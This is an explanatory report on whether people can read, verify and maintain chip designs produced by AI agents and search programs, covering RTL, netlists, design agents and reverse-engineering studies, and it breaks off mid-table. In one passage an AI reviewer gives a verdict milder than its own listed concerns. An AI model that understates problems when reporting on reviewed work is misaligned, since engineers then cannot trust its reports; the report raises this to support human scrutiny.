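# Whether people can still understand, verify and maintain chip designs written by AI

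## What it means to understand a chip design

Chip design turns a written description of what an integrated circuit must do into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can manufacture. The work proceeds in stages, from the description to code, then to a list of logic gates, and finally to the layout. Software tools have produced the gate lists and layouts for decades. AI systems now write the code as well, and some carry a design through every stage. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that went from a 219-word requirements document to the finished layout of a small processor in 12 hours without human help.

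Engineers are still responsible for a chip design written by AI. They have to decide whether it is correct before anyone pays to manufacture it, and afterwards they may have to fix it, adapt it for another product, or assure a customer that it contains nothing harmful. Whether they can do this for a circuit that no person wrote depends on what it means to understand a circuit and how much understanding each task requires.

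### From specification to layout

An arbiter is a circuit that shares one resource between several clients. For an arbiter that shares a memory between two clients, the specification, or written statement of what it must do, could be three sentences long: "In any clock cycle, at most one client gets the memory. If only one client requests it, that client gets it immediately. If both request it, it goes to the client that did not have the last turn." The architects who plan a chip write specifications like this, and the designers, verification engineers and programmers of the chip's software all work from them.

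A designer then writes the arbiter at register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic that computes their next values each clock cycle. In the language SystemVerilog it looks like this, with `&` for "and", `|` for "or" and `~` for "not":

```
module arbiter (
  input  logic clk, reset,
  input  logic r0, r1,     // requests
  output logic g0, g1      // grants
);
  logic last;              // 1 if client 1 was served last

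  assign g0 = r0 & (~r1 |  last);
  assign g1 = r1 & (~r0 | ~last);

  always_ff @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)    last <= 1'b1;
    else if (g0)  last <= 1'b0;
    else if (g1)  last <= 1'b1;
endmodule
```

Client 0 gets its grant, `g0`, if it requests one and either client 1 is not requesting or client 1 had the last turn. The rule for `g1` is the same with the clients swapped. The block at the bottom updates the one register, `last`, at each tick of the clock. Reset sets `last` to 1, as if client 1 had just had a turn, so client 0 wins the first tie. Although the text looks like a program, it describes hardware, so the two `assign` lines hold all the time instead of running one after the other. *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (Baartmans, Ensinger and colleagues, 2025) names this concurrency as one reason why reading RTL requires a grounding in digital logic that ordinary programming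 does not provide.

People read RTL more than any other form of a chip design. Its readers are its author, the colleagues whose blocks connect to it, and the verification engineers who write its testbench (the code that feeds inputs to the simulated design and checks the outputs).

Next comes synthesis, the automatic translation of RTL into a netlist: a list of logic gates and flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) and the wires between them. One correct netlist for the arbiter, with the names replaced by numbers and the cells in no particular order, is this:

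```
module m (input n1, n2, n3, n4, output n5, n6);
  nand2 u1 (.a(n11), .b(n9),  .y(n12));
  and2  u2 (.a(n4),  .b(n10), .y(n6));
  inv   u3 (.a(n7),           .y(n8));
  dff   u4 (.ck(n1), .d(n13), .q(n7));
  nand2 u5 (.a(n3),  .b(n7),  .y(n10));
  or2   u6 (.a(n2),  .b(n12), .y(n13));
  and2  u7 (.a(n3),  .b(n9),  .y(n5));
  nand2 u8 (.a(n4),  .b(n8),  .y(n9));
  nand2 u9 (.a(n7),  .b(n10), .y(n11));
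endmodule
```

A patient reader can work out that `n7` is `last` and that `n5` and `n6` are the grants, but the netlist no longer shows the RTL's rule that a grant updates `last`. No wire runs from either grant to the flip-flop that holds `last`. Instead, the gates compute its next value directly from the requests. If `last` is 1, it becomes the opposite of `r0`, and if `last` is 0, it becomes `r1`. The result is the same in every case and takes fewer gates.

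Synthesis has to preserve only a design's function. *RTLREX* (2026), which presents a method for recovering RTL from gates, notes that synthesis can obscure the original arithmetic and control structure, and that a single netlist corresponds to many equivalent pieces of RTL, such as an algebraic expression or a case statement. A reader therefore cannot tell from the gates alone which version the designer wrote.

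Ordinary tools preserve a little more than the listing above shows. They try to keep the names of registers and memories, but *Aligning Netlist to Source Code using SynAlign* (Garg and Renau, 2025) reports that typically only 5 to 20 percent of wire names survive synthesis. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the division into modules is also lost, along with the word-level structure, meaning the knowledge that a certain 32 wires together carry one number. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can work out hardware they did not design. One of its test designs, a small switch between two senders and three receivers, has 2,072 cells, compared with the arbiter's nine.

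Engineers seldom read netlists, and this was true long before AI. They read reports on the netlist's power, performance and area (PPA), which chip designers trade against each other. When a report shows a slow path through the gates, somebody has to find the RTL behind it. Garg and Renau describe weekly meetings at which the front-end team, which writes the RTL, and the back-end team, which turns it into a layout, match such paths to source code. They say that manual tracing often takes hours or days. Some teams give up some performance by skipping flattening, an optimization that removes the boundaries between modules, because it makes the matching harder.

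Finally, placement and routing tools give every gate a position and draw the wires. Tape-out is the release of this layout to the factory. Physical-design engineers check its geometry and timing, but almost nobody reads it for its logic except reverse engineers, who work back from a finished chip or its layout. In trials by Zhou and colleagues, AI agents wrote their own programs to extract a netlist from a layout. They found planted defects in two of four runs, compared with three of five when they had the netlist from the start. The runs that started from a layout also took about 27 percent more turns. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a reader loses rather little in layout and far more in synthesis.

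### What an error in silicon costs

A programmer can correct a logic error in released software with an update, but a chip's logic is physical. Software on the chip can sometimes work around a fault. Otherwise, the company must pay for a respin, which means correcting the design and manufacturing the chip again with new masks, the plates that print the pattern on the wafer. At the 3-nanometre generation, a set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars, and one respin can wipe out an entire product cycle, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Krishna and colleagues put the total cost of a leading-edge chip at well over $400 million and its development time at 18 to 36 months. They call a last-minute change to the RTL, shortly before tape-out, the most painful part of the process because it undoes finished work downstream and may introduce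 new errors.

Companies therefore put much of their effort into verification, the checking of a design before manufacture. Estimates of how much usually come from a survey that Siemens, which sells verification tools, conducts with the Wilson Research Group. The 2026 edition had 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs, chips whose logic the buyer can reconfigure. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a summary from Siemens' training site, reports that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. Specialists do only part of the verification. According to Siemens' *Part 8* of the 2022 results, design engineers spent 49 percent of their time on it, and some processor projects had five verification engineers for every designer.

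This effort rarely produces a chip that is ready for production at the first attempt. Only 5 percent of respondents on custom-chip projects reported such first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Siemens' *Part 12* of the 2022 results shows that the figure had stayed near 30 percent for two decades before falling to 24 percent that year. The long-term decline is less certain than the drop since 2024. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the survey recruited participants differently from 2024 on, so the 2022 and 2024 figures describe different populations, while the 2024 and 2026 figures are comparable.

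A respin does not always mean that someone made a mistake. In *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the toolmaker Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who runs the survey, warns against any single explanation for the fall in first-time success, and the 2026 results do not identify AI-written code as the cause.

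Logic errors were the leading reason for respins in 2022 and remain a major one. They came mainly from design mistakes, but also from specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. A circuit can therefore match its specification exactly and still be the wrong circuit. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* also describes products in which each block is correct and every planned test and proof succeeds, but which still fail because hardware, software and power management interact in a way that nobody had written down.

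### Knowing what, how and why

Baartmans and colleagues define design interpretability as human-readability, meaning that engineers can easily understand, communicate and modify the design. The definition treats several kinds of knowledge as one, but an engineer can have some of them without the others, even for a circuit as small as the arbiter.

Somebody who knows *what* the arbiter does can predict its grants from its requests. The netlist already contains all of this information, since anyone can simulate it cycle by cycle, and Zhou and colleagues make the same point about netlists in general. But owning the file doesn't amount to understanding the circuit. The useful form of this knowledge is a summary, such as "never two grants at once, and a client that keeps asking waits at most one cycle".

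To know *how* it does this is to know its mechanism, in which one bit records who went last and is used to break ties. One way to find this out is to read the RTL. *DUET* (2025), a study of AI agents for hardware design, argues that expert designers learn a complex design by combining reading with experiments, in which they form a guess about the design, test it in simulation and revise it.

Neither listing shows the design intent, meaning why the arbiter takes turns. If client 0 feeds a display that flickers when it waits for more than one cycle, the alternation is essential, and an engineer who later gives client 1 priority will make the display flicker. If the designer simply copied the scheme from an older chip, the same change is harmless. The reason for the reset value of 1 is also unclear. It may be there so that client 0 can load the start-up code, or the designer may have chosen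 it arbitrarily. The code would be the same either way, so only a comment, a document or a colleague's memory can settle these questions.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much the first two kinds can differ. They gave an AI agent, GPT-6.1-sol, a specification and a netlist with eight planted defects, and asked for tests that would expose each defect. Under one wording of the task, the agent spent 33 percent of its actions analysing the gates. Under another, which called the circuit a black box and asked for an executable model of correct behaviour, it spent only 2 percent. Instead, it wrote the model from the specification and compared outputs. The agent succeeded in six of nine runs with the first wording and three of five with the second, though so few runs could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the agent could evidently find out that a circuit was wrong, and in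 which respects, while hardly examining how it worked.

### Four jobs that need understanding

*Judging correctness* means deciding whether the circuit does what it should. This mainly requires knowing what the circuit does and having a specification good enough to compare it with. Knowing how the circuit works also helps with some details that tests from outside rarely hit. Zhou and colleagues deliberately based the difficulty of their tasks on such details, which a reader can derive from the circuit's structure. Examples include the width of a counter and whether a count that reaches its maximum stays there or wraps round to zero.

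*Finding the cause of a fault* requires knowing how the design works, stage by stage, because a failed comparison shows only the symptom. While the agent Design Conductor was building its processor, a simulation showed that the third value written to a register was wrong and had gone to the wrong register. The processor had fetched the instruction after a jump, as it was meant to, but had then failed to discard it. The registers themselves were working correctly.

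Engineers do most of their reading while debugging. Baartmans and colleagues cite surveys in which debugging takes 44 percent of verification effort, more than twice the share spent running simulations, and Murphy (2025), in *AI RTL Generation versus AI RTL Verification*, gives 47 percent. Baartmans and colleagues infer that up to a third of the design cycle may go into reading code, logs and other records to find faults, but they assume that verification takes 70 percent of the cycle. If it takes about half, as in the 2026 survey, debugging takes between a fifth and a quarter of the cycle, and some of that time goes into things other than reading.

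*Changing the design* requires knowing how it works and often why. Suppose that, late in the project, the arbiter must refuse client 0 whenever a new signal, `hold`, is on. In the RTL, an engineer adds `& ~hold` to the line for `g0`, and the register stays correct because it follows the grant. However, engineers often make late changes directly in the netlist, as engineering change orders (ECOs). The netlist's register follows the requests, so if the engineer makes the obvious edit and adds a gate on the output `n5`, the register will record a turn that client 0 never had, and client 0 will lose again at the next tie. To avoid this mistake, the engineer has to know that `n7` stands for "who was served last", which the gates do not show.

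Hard-to-change RTL existed before AI. High-level synthesis tools, which translate C programs into RTL, produce code with very long, unintelligible names and logic that is hard to follow. Baartmans and colleagues say that this code is nearly impossible to tune further by hand, and that chip teams with strict speed or power targets are less likely to use it even as a first draft. Murphy similarly asks whether an RTL designer can readily maintain an AI-generated block, even if it works.

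*Auditing* is the search for functions that nobody asked for. These may be leftovers, accidents or hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits inserted somewhere along the supply chain. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) list Trojan detection among the main uses of hardware reverse engineering in *SoK*, their survey of two decades of the field. An arbiter with a few extra flip-flops could work correctly until client 1 sent a particular pattern of requests over forty cycles, then refuse client 0 permanently. Test plans come from specifications, which wouldn't mention that pattern. The auditor must therefore work out why every part of the circuit is there, because knowing how it behaves in the cases people anticipated wouldn't reveal the extra function.

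Published trials are weaker evidence about this job than their labels suggest. Zhou and colleagues call one group of their tasks "audit", but they tell the agent how many defects they planted and give it a specification that each defect violates. This makes the task closer to judging correctness, since a real auditor does not know whether there are any defects to find. Such an auditor may not be able to rely on the research on reading netlists. Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of tools and data published with the 187 papers in their survey, and could reproduce the key results with only seven.

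## How AI systems produce hardware designs and what they leave to read

Engineers who check, repair or audit a chip can read only what the design process left behind, which varies with how the AI system works. Some write RTL from a specification, much as a designer would. Others rewrite parts of existing RTL to save area or power. Some programs search for a good arrangement of gates without writing any RTL, an approach that dates back to the 1990s.

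### Writing RTL from a specification

Most systems that write RTL from a specification are agents. An agent runs a large language model in a loop with ordinary tools, such as a text editor, a command line and a simulator, and the model receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. Design Conductor, an agent from the company Verkor, built a small processor called VerCore in 12 hours. Krishna and colleagues published excerpts from the documents the agent wrote along the way, so a reader can follow the design from request to layout.

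The 219-word requirements document specifies a processor that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set, with 32-bit integer arithmetic and multiplication. It requires a five-stage pipeline, which lets the processor work on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It sets a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, a maximum average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the goal of scoring as high as possible on the CoreMark benchmark. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, a compiler and Spike, a RISC-V simulator that served as the reference model.

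The agent started with a design proposal, which lists the signals in each of the five stages and the rules for holding an instruction back when it needs a value that is not ready yet. Most of the proposal explains how the processor works, but a few lines explain why it was designed that way. In RISC-V, register x0 always holds zero, so the registers have to ignore writes to it. The proposal includes a check for this at the registers and a second check on the signal that announces a write. The stated reason for the second check is to keep writes to x0 out of the program that compares the processor with Spike. An engineer who had only the RTL would see the second check as redundant and might delete it to save a gate. The processor would still work, but its testbench might start reporting errors.

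Next, a subagent (a separate session of the same system) reviewed the proposal. For the multiplier, it traced seven scenarios cycle by cycle, such as two multiplications in a row or a multiplication next to a branch. It listed no critical issues, two "major concerns" and three minor ones, and its verdict was "approve with minor concerns". A person who relies on such a review has to notice that the verdict is milder than the findings, and that the same system wrote and reviewed the proposal.

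The agent then wrote the modules one at a time, each with its own testbench, and moved on only when the tests passed. After joining the modules, it wrote a larger testbench that ran compiled programs on the design and compared every register value and memory access with Spike's. Where the results differed, it turned the simulator's recording of the signals into a table and wrote Python scripts to find the first mismatch. This is how it found the instruction that VerCore failed to discard after a jump. The proposal had called for that discard, so anyone who had learned the design from the proposal alone would have been wrong about what the circuit did.

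Once the test programs passed, the agent read timing reports, changed the RTL to shorten the slow paths, and revised the proposal to match. It took several variants to layout before choosing one. When Verkor stopped the run after a fixed amount of computation, the best version reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target. The layout uses ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre process, so no factory has made the chip.

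VerCore's readers have RTL with separate modules for the stages, along with a proposal, reviews and debugging notes. Its conventional structure may help them as much as the documents do. The five stages are those of the textbook processor, and Krishna and colleagues remark that the agent ended up with the same slowest path as the original MIPS processor, a classic five-stage design. Some people in the industry objected that the underlying models had probably seen open RISC-V designs in training, which would make the task easier. Verkor's team calls this specious. Either way, an engineer can read a design much faster if it resembles dozens of others.

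The agent's explanations call for more caution than the structure of its designs. Krishna and colleagues observed the models reasoning about Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, and in one case concluding that fewer dependent lines of code would make a circuit faster. Timing reports exposed these errors and the agent corrected its RTL, but no tool would have flagged the same misconception in a comment or a design document.

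Two months later, the team's *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a larger project, an 80-hour run that produced VerTQ, an accelerator for language models. While generating text, a language model stores a large set of numbers about the text so far. VerTQ sits between a processor and its memory, compresses these numbers with Google's TurboQuant method, and does part of the model's arithmetic on the compressed data. The users gave the agent about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version. They suggested where VerTQ might sit but left its interfaces and internal architecture to the agent, which wrote its own specifications. The finished design has 5,129 floating-point units and a 240-cycle pipeline.

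Convention is little help with VerTQ, because the team knew of no other hardware for TurboQuant. The agent also built its own arithmetic units instead of using standard ones, and their outputs differed slightly from the software's. Each difference could have been a bug, so the agent had to trace every one to its cause. Most were reasonable sacrifices of accuracy to save hardware resources, but one was a real fault. A polynomial that approximated negative exponentials was too inaccurate in some situations, and the agent replaced it with a fifth-degree polynomial, factored in a way that the team believes is new. An engineer reading the RTL will see only constants and multiplications, and will find out why the polynomial is fifth-degree only if somebody kept the debugging history.

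Agents also restructure designs more readily than people do. When the team changed VerTQ's timing target after an initial version was ready, the agent reorganized large parts of the design. It also built an encryption core in two very different forms, one around the lookup tables of an FPGA and the other as a 60-stage pipeline of gates. Krishna and colleagues present this as an advantage, because such restructuring is slow and error-prone for human engineers. But an engineer who has learned one version may have to start again with the next.

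Some of Design Conductor's records are easy to use. In its description of a floating-point adder, the circuit has eleven stages and no feedback or stalls, and each result appears eleven cycles after its inputs. An engineer can check this against the RTL without following the arithmetic. Other records are more scattered. For a change to an existing network switch, the users asked the agent to document its progress in a channel of Slack, the workplace chat service, where a later maintainer may not think to look. A simple question to the agent about how many floating-point units a design contained could also lead to 20 minutes of rechecking the code. Krishna and colleagues name human review as the major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for the designers to think through the main speed, power and area constraints at the start, which makes the result more likely to suit them but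 no easier to read.

Verkor's agents worked alone between request and result, but Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, kept a person involved throughout. The human set the goals for each stage, proposed broad directions, approved work and decided when to stop. Agents did the detailed design, wrote all the RTL and verified it. In some of the work, an orchestrator model wrote tasks and reviewed results, while a smaller model carried out the tasks. Together they turned a simple processor that completes one instruction per cycle into one that can start three instructions at once and run them out of order.

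The records for three of the adopted changes show that little of this work passed through the human. The person sent 11 messages to the orchestrator, which issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews. The workers ran 115 simulations and built 29 candidate designs. Itoh and Kadomoto warn that these counts are incomplete, but the proportions suggest that the person knew the direction of each change well and had read few of its lines.

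However, this team's records document its reasons more systematically than Verkor's published excerpts do. Every task included the idea behind the change and the conditions for accepting it. Every candidate had an identifier and a link to the design it came from, and the team saved each candidate's RTL, settings and logs with the decision to accept or reject it. A maintainer who wonders why a block looks as it does can follow these links back and see which alternatives failed.

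One fault shows why such a history is useful. A candidate with a new branch predictor needed fewer cycles than its predecessor in a test of ten iterations, but almost 10 percent more over 8,000 iterations on a real FPGA. An agent traced each iteration and found that the processor slowed down abruptly at iteration 238 and never recovered. The cause was the load-wait predictor, which predicts whether an instruction that reads memory must wait for earlier writes. If a read had gone too early and the processor had to repeat it, the predictor could store a value that made the read wait every time from then on. The read then never went too early again, so the predictor was not updated again. The program's results were correct throughout, so comparing results could not have exposed the fault. Explaining it required knowing how two mechanisms interacted, and a person who inherited the processor without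 the diagnosis would have had to work that out again.

OpenAI tested this kind of design on a larger scale in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026. According to the Japanese press account *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company gave its models written requirements for two small RISC-V processors and a template for connecting them to the rest of the system. The models chose the pipeline and data flow themselves. A design scored zero if it failed the simulation checks or took more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions it could execute per second. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged more than 0.7 on one processor and about 0.75 on the other, where 1.0 was the best result of any run.

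OpenAI also asked its models to speed up the existing, human-written RTL of the same two processors. All five models scored higher when they started from the requirements than when they started from this code. OpenAI cautions that a new design could leave out features such as performance counters, which would explain part of the difference. But if the result holds under stricter rules, design teams will have a reason to discard code that people wrote and understood, even where they could have kept most of it. Neither task's scoring rewarded readable code.

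Most of these processors belong to families that engineers know well, but future ones may not. A startup says that AI agents designed an entirely new processor architecture, Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor in tests before manufacture. Engineers trying to understand an entirely new architecture would have no textbook to compare it with.

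### Rewriting circuits that engineers have already optimized

Companies rarely design chips from scratch. They own RTL that specialists have tuned over several generations, and an AI system can search it for savings that the specialists missed. The system takes in working code, with its names, comments and module boundaries, and returns a changed version of the same files.

Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with the chipmaker Broadcom, contains design changes proposed by AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models found savings in two parts of the chip. In the vector unit, which runs many calculations in parallel, they proposed different logic for the adders, multipliers and number conversions. They also moved the boundaries between pipeline stages so that operations could share hardware and fewer intermediate results had to be stored. In the matrix unit, they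 redesigned one multiplier to take about 15 percent less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. The design team estimates that the changes reduced logic cell area by about 13 percent in the vector unit and 10 percent in the matrix unit. Engineers confirmed that the changes work on the first manufactured chips.

These rewrites change what a reader has to know. If two operations share an adder, an engineer who alters it for one must also consider the other. If a multiplier delivers its result a cycle earlier, the logic around it must account for the new timing. The new version then no longer matches the original cycle for cycle, which makes it harder to prove that the two are equivalent.

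In work with the chipmaker AMD, OpenAI's models rewrote SystemVerilog for calculation, control and data movement in blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, and Synopsys tools checked that each rewritten part behaved as before. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14 percent in power, performance and area (PPA) over already highly optimized designs, and says the work achieved about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to manufacturing, and added others to its production files for future products. It also found single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship central processor.

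All these figures come from OpenAI, and 日本時事新聞 could not find a statement from AMD. OpenAI did not name the products or say when they will ship. "Up to 14 percent" is the best case, and 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese press account, cautions that results for particular blocks do not imply the same gain for a whole processor. Neither account shows any of the code before or after a change, or mentions whether AMD's engineers edited the AI's version or updated its comments. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how readable the new RTL is.

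The best public hint comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said that none of the improvements to the company's chip were beyond human designers. When the company's experts looked at them afterwards, he said, they recognized ideas from their own lists that they would have needed another month to reach. Brockman has an interest in a favourable account, and an expert who recognizes a trick may still find the new code awkward to change. But if he is right, specialists could at least explain these changes once they saw them.

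AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs, has a language model propose edits to them, and retains the versions that score best in automatic tests. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it found a small rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix unit of a TPU, Google's own AI chip. Google's designers checked the change before they accepted it for an upcoming chip. The synthesis tools had independently found the same saving at a later stage of the design process. A rewrite like this leaves the RTL simpler, since a reader no longer has to wonder what the extra bits are for.

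A rewrite can also go the other way. In the arbiter's original RTL, the block that updates `last` follows the grants. A system that looks for fewer gates could replace that whole block with this, where `a ? b : c` means "`b` if `a` is 1, otherwise `c`":

```
  always_ff @(posedge clk)
    last <= reset | (last ? ~r0 : r1);
```

The new version is shorter, keeps every name and gives the same grants in every cycle. It is the same logic that synthesis had already produced in the arbiter's netlist. But it removes the link between a grant and the record of who was served. In the original RTL, an engineer could safely add `& ~hold` to the line for `g0`. In the new version, that edit causes the same false record as the late change to the netlist did, so the mistake can now be made in the code that everybody reads.

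A comment kept from the old block can make matters worse. Suppose the comment is "remember who was granted last". Under the present rules, it would still describe the register's purpose correctly, but it would hide the fact that the new logic no longer uses the grants. Equivalence tools compare circuits and ignore comments, so a rewrite can pass every check and still have misleading documentation.

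### Searching for gates directly

Language models work on text, and even their strangest RTL has names and some structure that a person can follow. A search program can instead work directly on the circuit. It needs only a way to change a candidate circuit and a way to score it, and the winning circuit may come with no explanation of how it works.

The adders in some of NVIDIA's graphics processors are a mild case. The hard part of adding two binary numbers quickly is the carry, which may have to travel through every position. For each position *i*, one signal, *g*, records whether the two bits create a carry there, and another, *p*, whether they would pass on a carry from below. Two neighbouring groups of positions, with the higher one on the left, then combine into one by the rule

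(*g*, *p*) ∘ (*g′*, *p′*) = (*g* or (*p* and *g′*), *p* and *p′*).

Designers can merge neighbouring groups in any order and get the same result. They can therefore choose among a huge number of merging patterns, which all add correctly but differ in speed and size. Engineers have used a few regular patterns for decades.

In *PrefixRL* (2021), Roy, Raiman and colleagues trained a neural network to design better adders by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores for its actions. At each step, the network added or removed one point where the adder merges intermediate results, software repaired the design if necessary, and a synthesis tool measured the resulting adder's speed and area. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a 64-bit adder 25 percent smaller than a commercial tool's at the same speed. It also says that the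 company's Hopper generation of graphics processors contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

An engineer can know exactly what such an adder does, because every legal pattern produces a circuit that adds correctly. The mechanism is familiar too, since each merging point applies the same rule. But the engineer cannot recover any reason for the particular pattern beyond the fact that it scored well with one synthesis tool and one library of gates. This hardly matters for an adder, because the search space guarantees a correct circuit, nobody needs to modify the pattern by hand, and the company can run the search again if the requirements change.

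A processor offers no such guarantee. Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, generated one from examples of inputs and the outputs they should produce, with no RTL to start from. Their method relies on the fact that any logic function can be split on one of its inputs *x*:

*f* = (*x* and *f*₁) or (not *x* and *f*₀),

where *f*₁ is the function with *x* set to 1 and *f*₀ the function with *x* set to 0. Repeated splitting would eventually give a complete circuit, but one far too large to build. The program therefore sampled the examples, guessed when a part of the function was constant or similar enough to another part to share its logic, and split further where the guess proved wrong. Within five hours it produced a 32-bit RISC-V processor. The manufactured chip ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 80486SX, a processor from 1991.

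The result was a graph of decisions without the names, modules or comments a designer would have supplied. Cheng and colleagues examined it and recognized a control unit and an arithmetic unit, the broad division of most computers since the 1940s, which they say the machine rediscovered. This block-diagram explanation would help an engineer decide where to look for a fault in an addition, but the individual decisions in the graph came from samples and guesses, so most of them have no design intent behind them. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing to be confident that the processor is correct.

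In a much older and extreme case, Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used simulated evolution to configure a 100-cell corner of an FPGA. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock to measure time. Thompson began with random configurations, loaded each into the real chip, scored its output, and bred the best ones with small random changes. After several thousand generations, one configuration separated the two tones almost perfectly.

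Thompson knew every bit of this configuration but still could not explain it. He fixed cells at constant values one at a time and found that only 32 of them mattered. A signal crosses such a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, but one period of even the faster tone is 20,000 times as long, so it was unclear how so few cells could measure it. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. They presumably acted on their neighbours through some physical effect not shown in the wiring diagram. The configuration also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip. Thompson and Layzell (1999) later traced the feedback loops that the circuit depended on, but did not fully explain how it told the tones apart.

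Thompson's circuit is a poor warning about today's chips, though it is often used as one about all machine-made designs. Standard design flows require signals to settle before the next clock tick, and they use cells that behave as their models predict. Under these rules, a netlist contains everything that determines the logic, even if it is hard to read. PrefixRL's adders, the 2023 processor and all the RTL from language models follow these rules. Thompson's search could break them because it scored designs on the physical chip, so even someone with the complete configuration and unlimited time could not understand the resulting circuit.

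### Measurements of AI-written RTL

The reports on these systems contain careful measurements of speed and area but hardly any of the text that people would have to read. The nearest thing to a routine quality check is lint, a program that examines RTL without running it and warns about suspicious constructions, such as an unused signal or a connection between wires of different widths. Itoh and Kadomoto included lint in their functional checks but do not give the number or type of warnings. Neither they nor Krishna and colleagues state how many lines of RTL their agents wrote or what share were comments, and neither team reports a trial in which an outside engineer tried to explain or modify the code.

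The size of the hardware is only a rough measure of how much a reader has to understand. Itoh and Kadomoto's final processor uses 30,344 lookup tables, the basic logic units of an FPGA, while NaxRiscv, an open-source design, uses about 13,300. With more than twice as many lookup tables, the new processor does 12 percent more work per clock cycle on the CoreMark benchmark, although the two projects used different settings and the designs differ in scope. A larger design usually contains more to understand, but some of its size can come from repetition. Design Conductor's encryption core, for example, contains 160 copies of one small block, which a reader needs to understand only once.

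Counting lines or lint warnings could make a worse design look better. The rewritten arbiter has fewer lines than the original and would pass the same lint checks, but it is easier to break. A better test would be to give engineers both versions, ask them to add `hold`, and count how many succeed with each. For such a trial, researchers could use the samples of processor RTL that Itoh and Kadomoto have put online, along with some of the conversations that produced them.

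## How well people read circuits they did not design

The closest evidence on whether engineers can read an AI-written circuit comes from hardware reverse engineers, who work without help from a circuit's designers. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, argued that analysts with enough resources will always succeed, so the useful question is how long they take. Nobody then had a sound way to measure the human part of the effort, but a few experiments have since begun to measure it.

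### Finding 54 components among 4,653

Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, recorded nine people reading an unfamiliar netlist. Eight were cyber security students who had just finished a 14-week course, with six weeks of theory and eight of practice on easier tasks. The ninth was an expert with five years' experience. The netlist, made for an FPGA, had 4,653 components and no names, modules or hierarchy. The participants were looking for a mark of ownership hidden in the logic, and only 54 components were related to it. They had a research paper that explained this kind of mark, but they had to work out for themselves how to recognize it among the gates.

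All eight students solved the task, taking between 169 and 398 minutes, with an average of 254. The expert took 162. Becker and colleagues logged every script the participants ran and every component they selected, and found that all nine went through the same three phases. The participants first looked for candidates, components whose arrangement suggested they might belong to the mark. Then they worked out what the candidates did, which showed that 30 of the 50 carried the mark. Finally, they used this knowledge to modify the netlist.

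The students spent 12 percent of their time on the first phase, 58 percent on the second and 30 percent on the third. They spotted suspicious patterns of gates quickly and spent most of their time working out what the patterns did. They automated much of this work. The average student ran 117 scripts and selected 123 components by hand, which is less than 3 percent of the netlist even if all 123 were different.

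Only 47 percent of the fastest student's scripts were free of syntax errors, compared with 73 percent of the slowest student's. But the fastest student inspected the relevant components before writing code for the second phase, divided the problem into parts, and reused the solution to one part for the others. This student also wrote the second-phase scripts with the third phase in mind. The slowest student began the second phase without a clear plan, and later spent about 70 minutes stuck on a problem that the fastest solved in ten, although the course had taught both students the methods they needed to solve it.

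Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, may have affected how quickly the students worked. The fastest student scored 126 on a standard test of it and the slowest 108, and higher scorers were mostly faster. Only seven students took the test, and the lowest scorer did not fit the pattern, so Becker and colleagues offer the link only as a hypothesis. If it holds, circuits that require a reader to combine many facts at once will be harder to understand than their size suggests. In the rewritten arbiter, for example, an engineer has to keep both grant rules in mind to see that `last` still records which requester was served.

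### Testing more people on smaller circuits

Experts are scarce and training students takes months, so the same group built a game that beginners can play in a web browser. *REVERSIM* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's circuits, which have AND, OR and NOT gates, three switches and up to three outputs. The player has to set the switches so that every lamp lights up and no current reaches a danger sign. There are only eight possible settings, but the player loses points and has to wait after each wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

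The researchers recruited 109 people online, most of whom knew very little about digital circuits, and 99 finished. The results below are for the 73 who did not run out of time. Each range covers the tasks of one type, and the times include only people who solved the task.

| Type of task | Solved at first attempt | Solved eventually | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 74–84% | 95–99% | 22–23 seconds |
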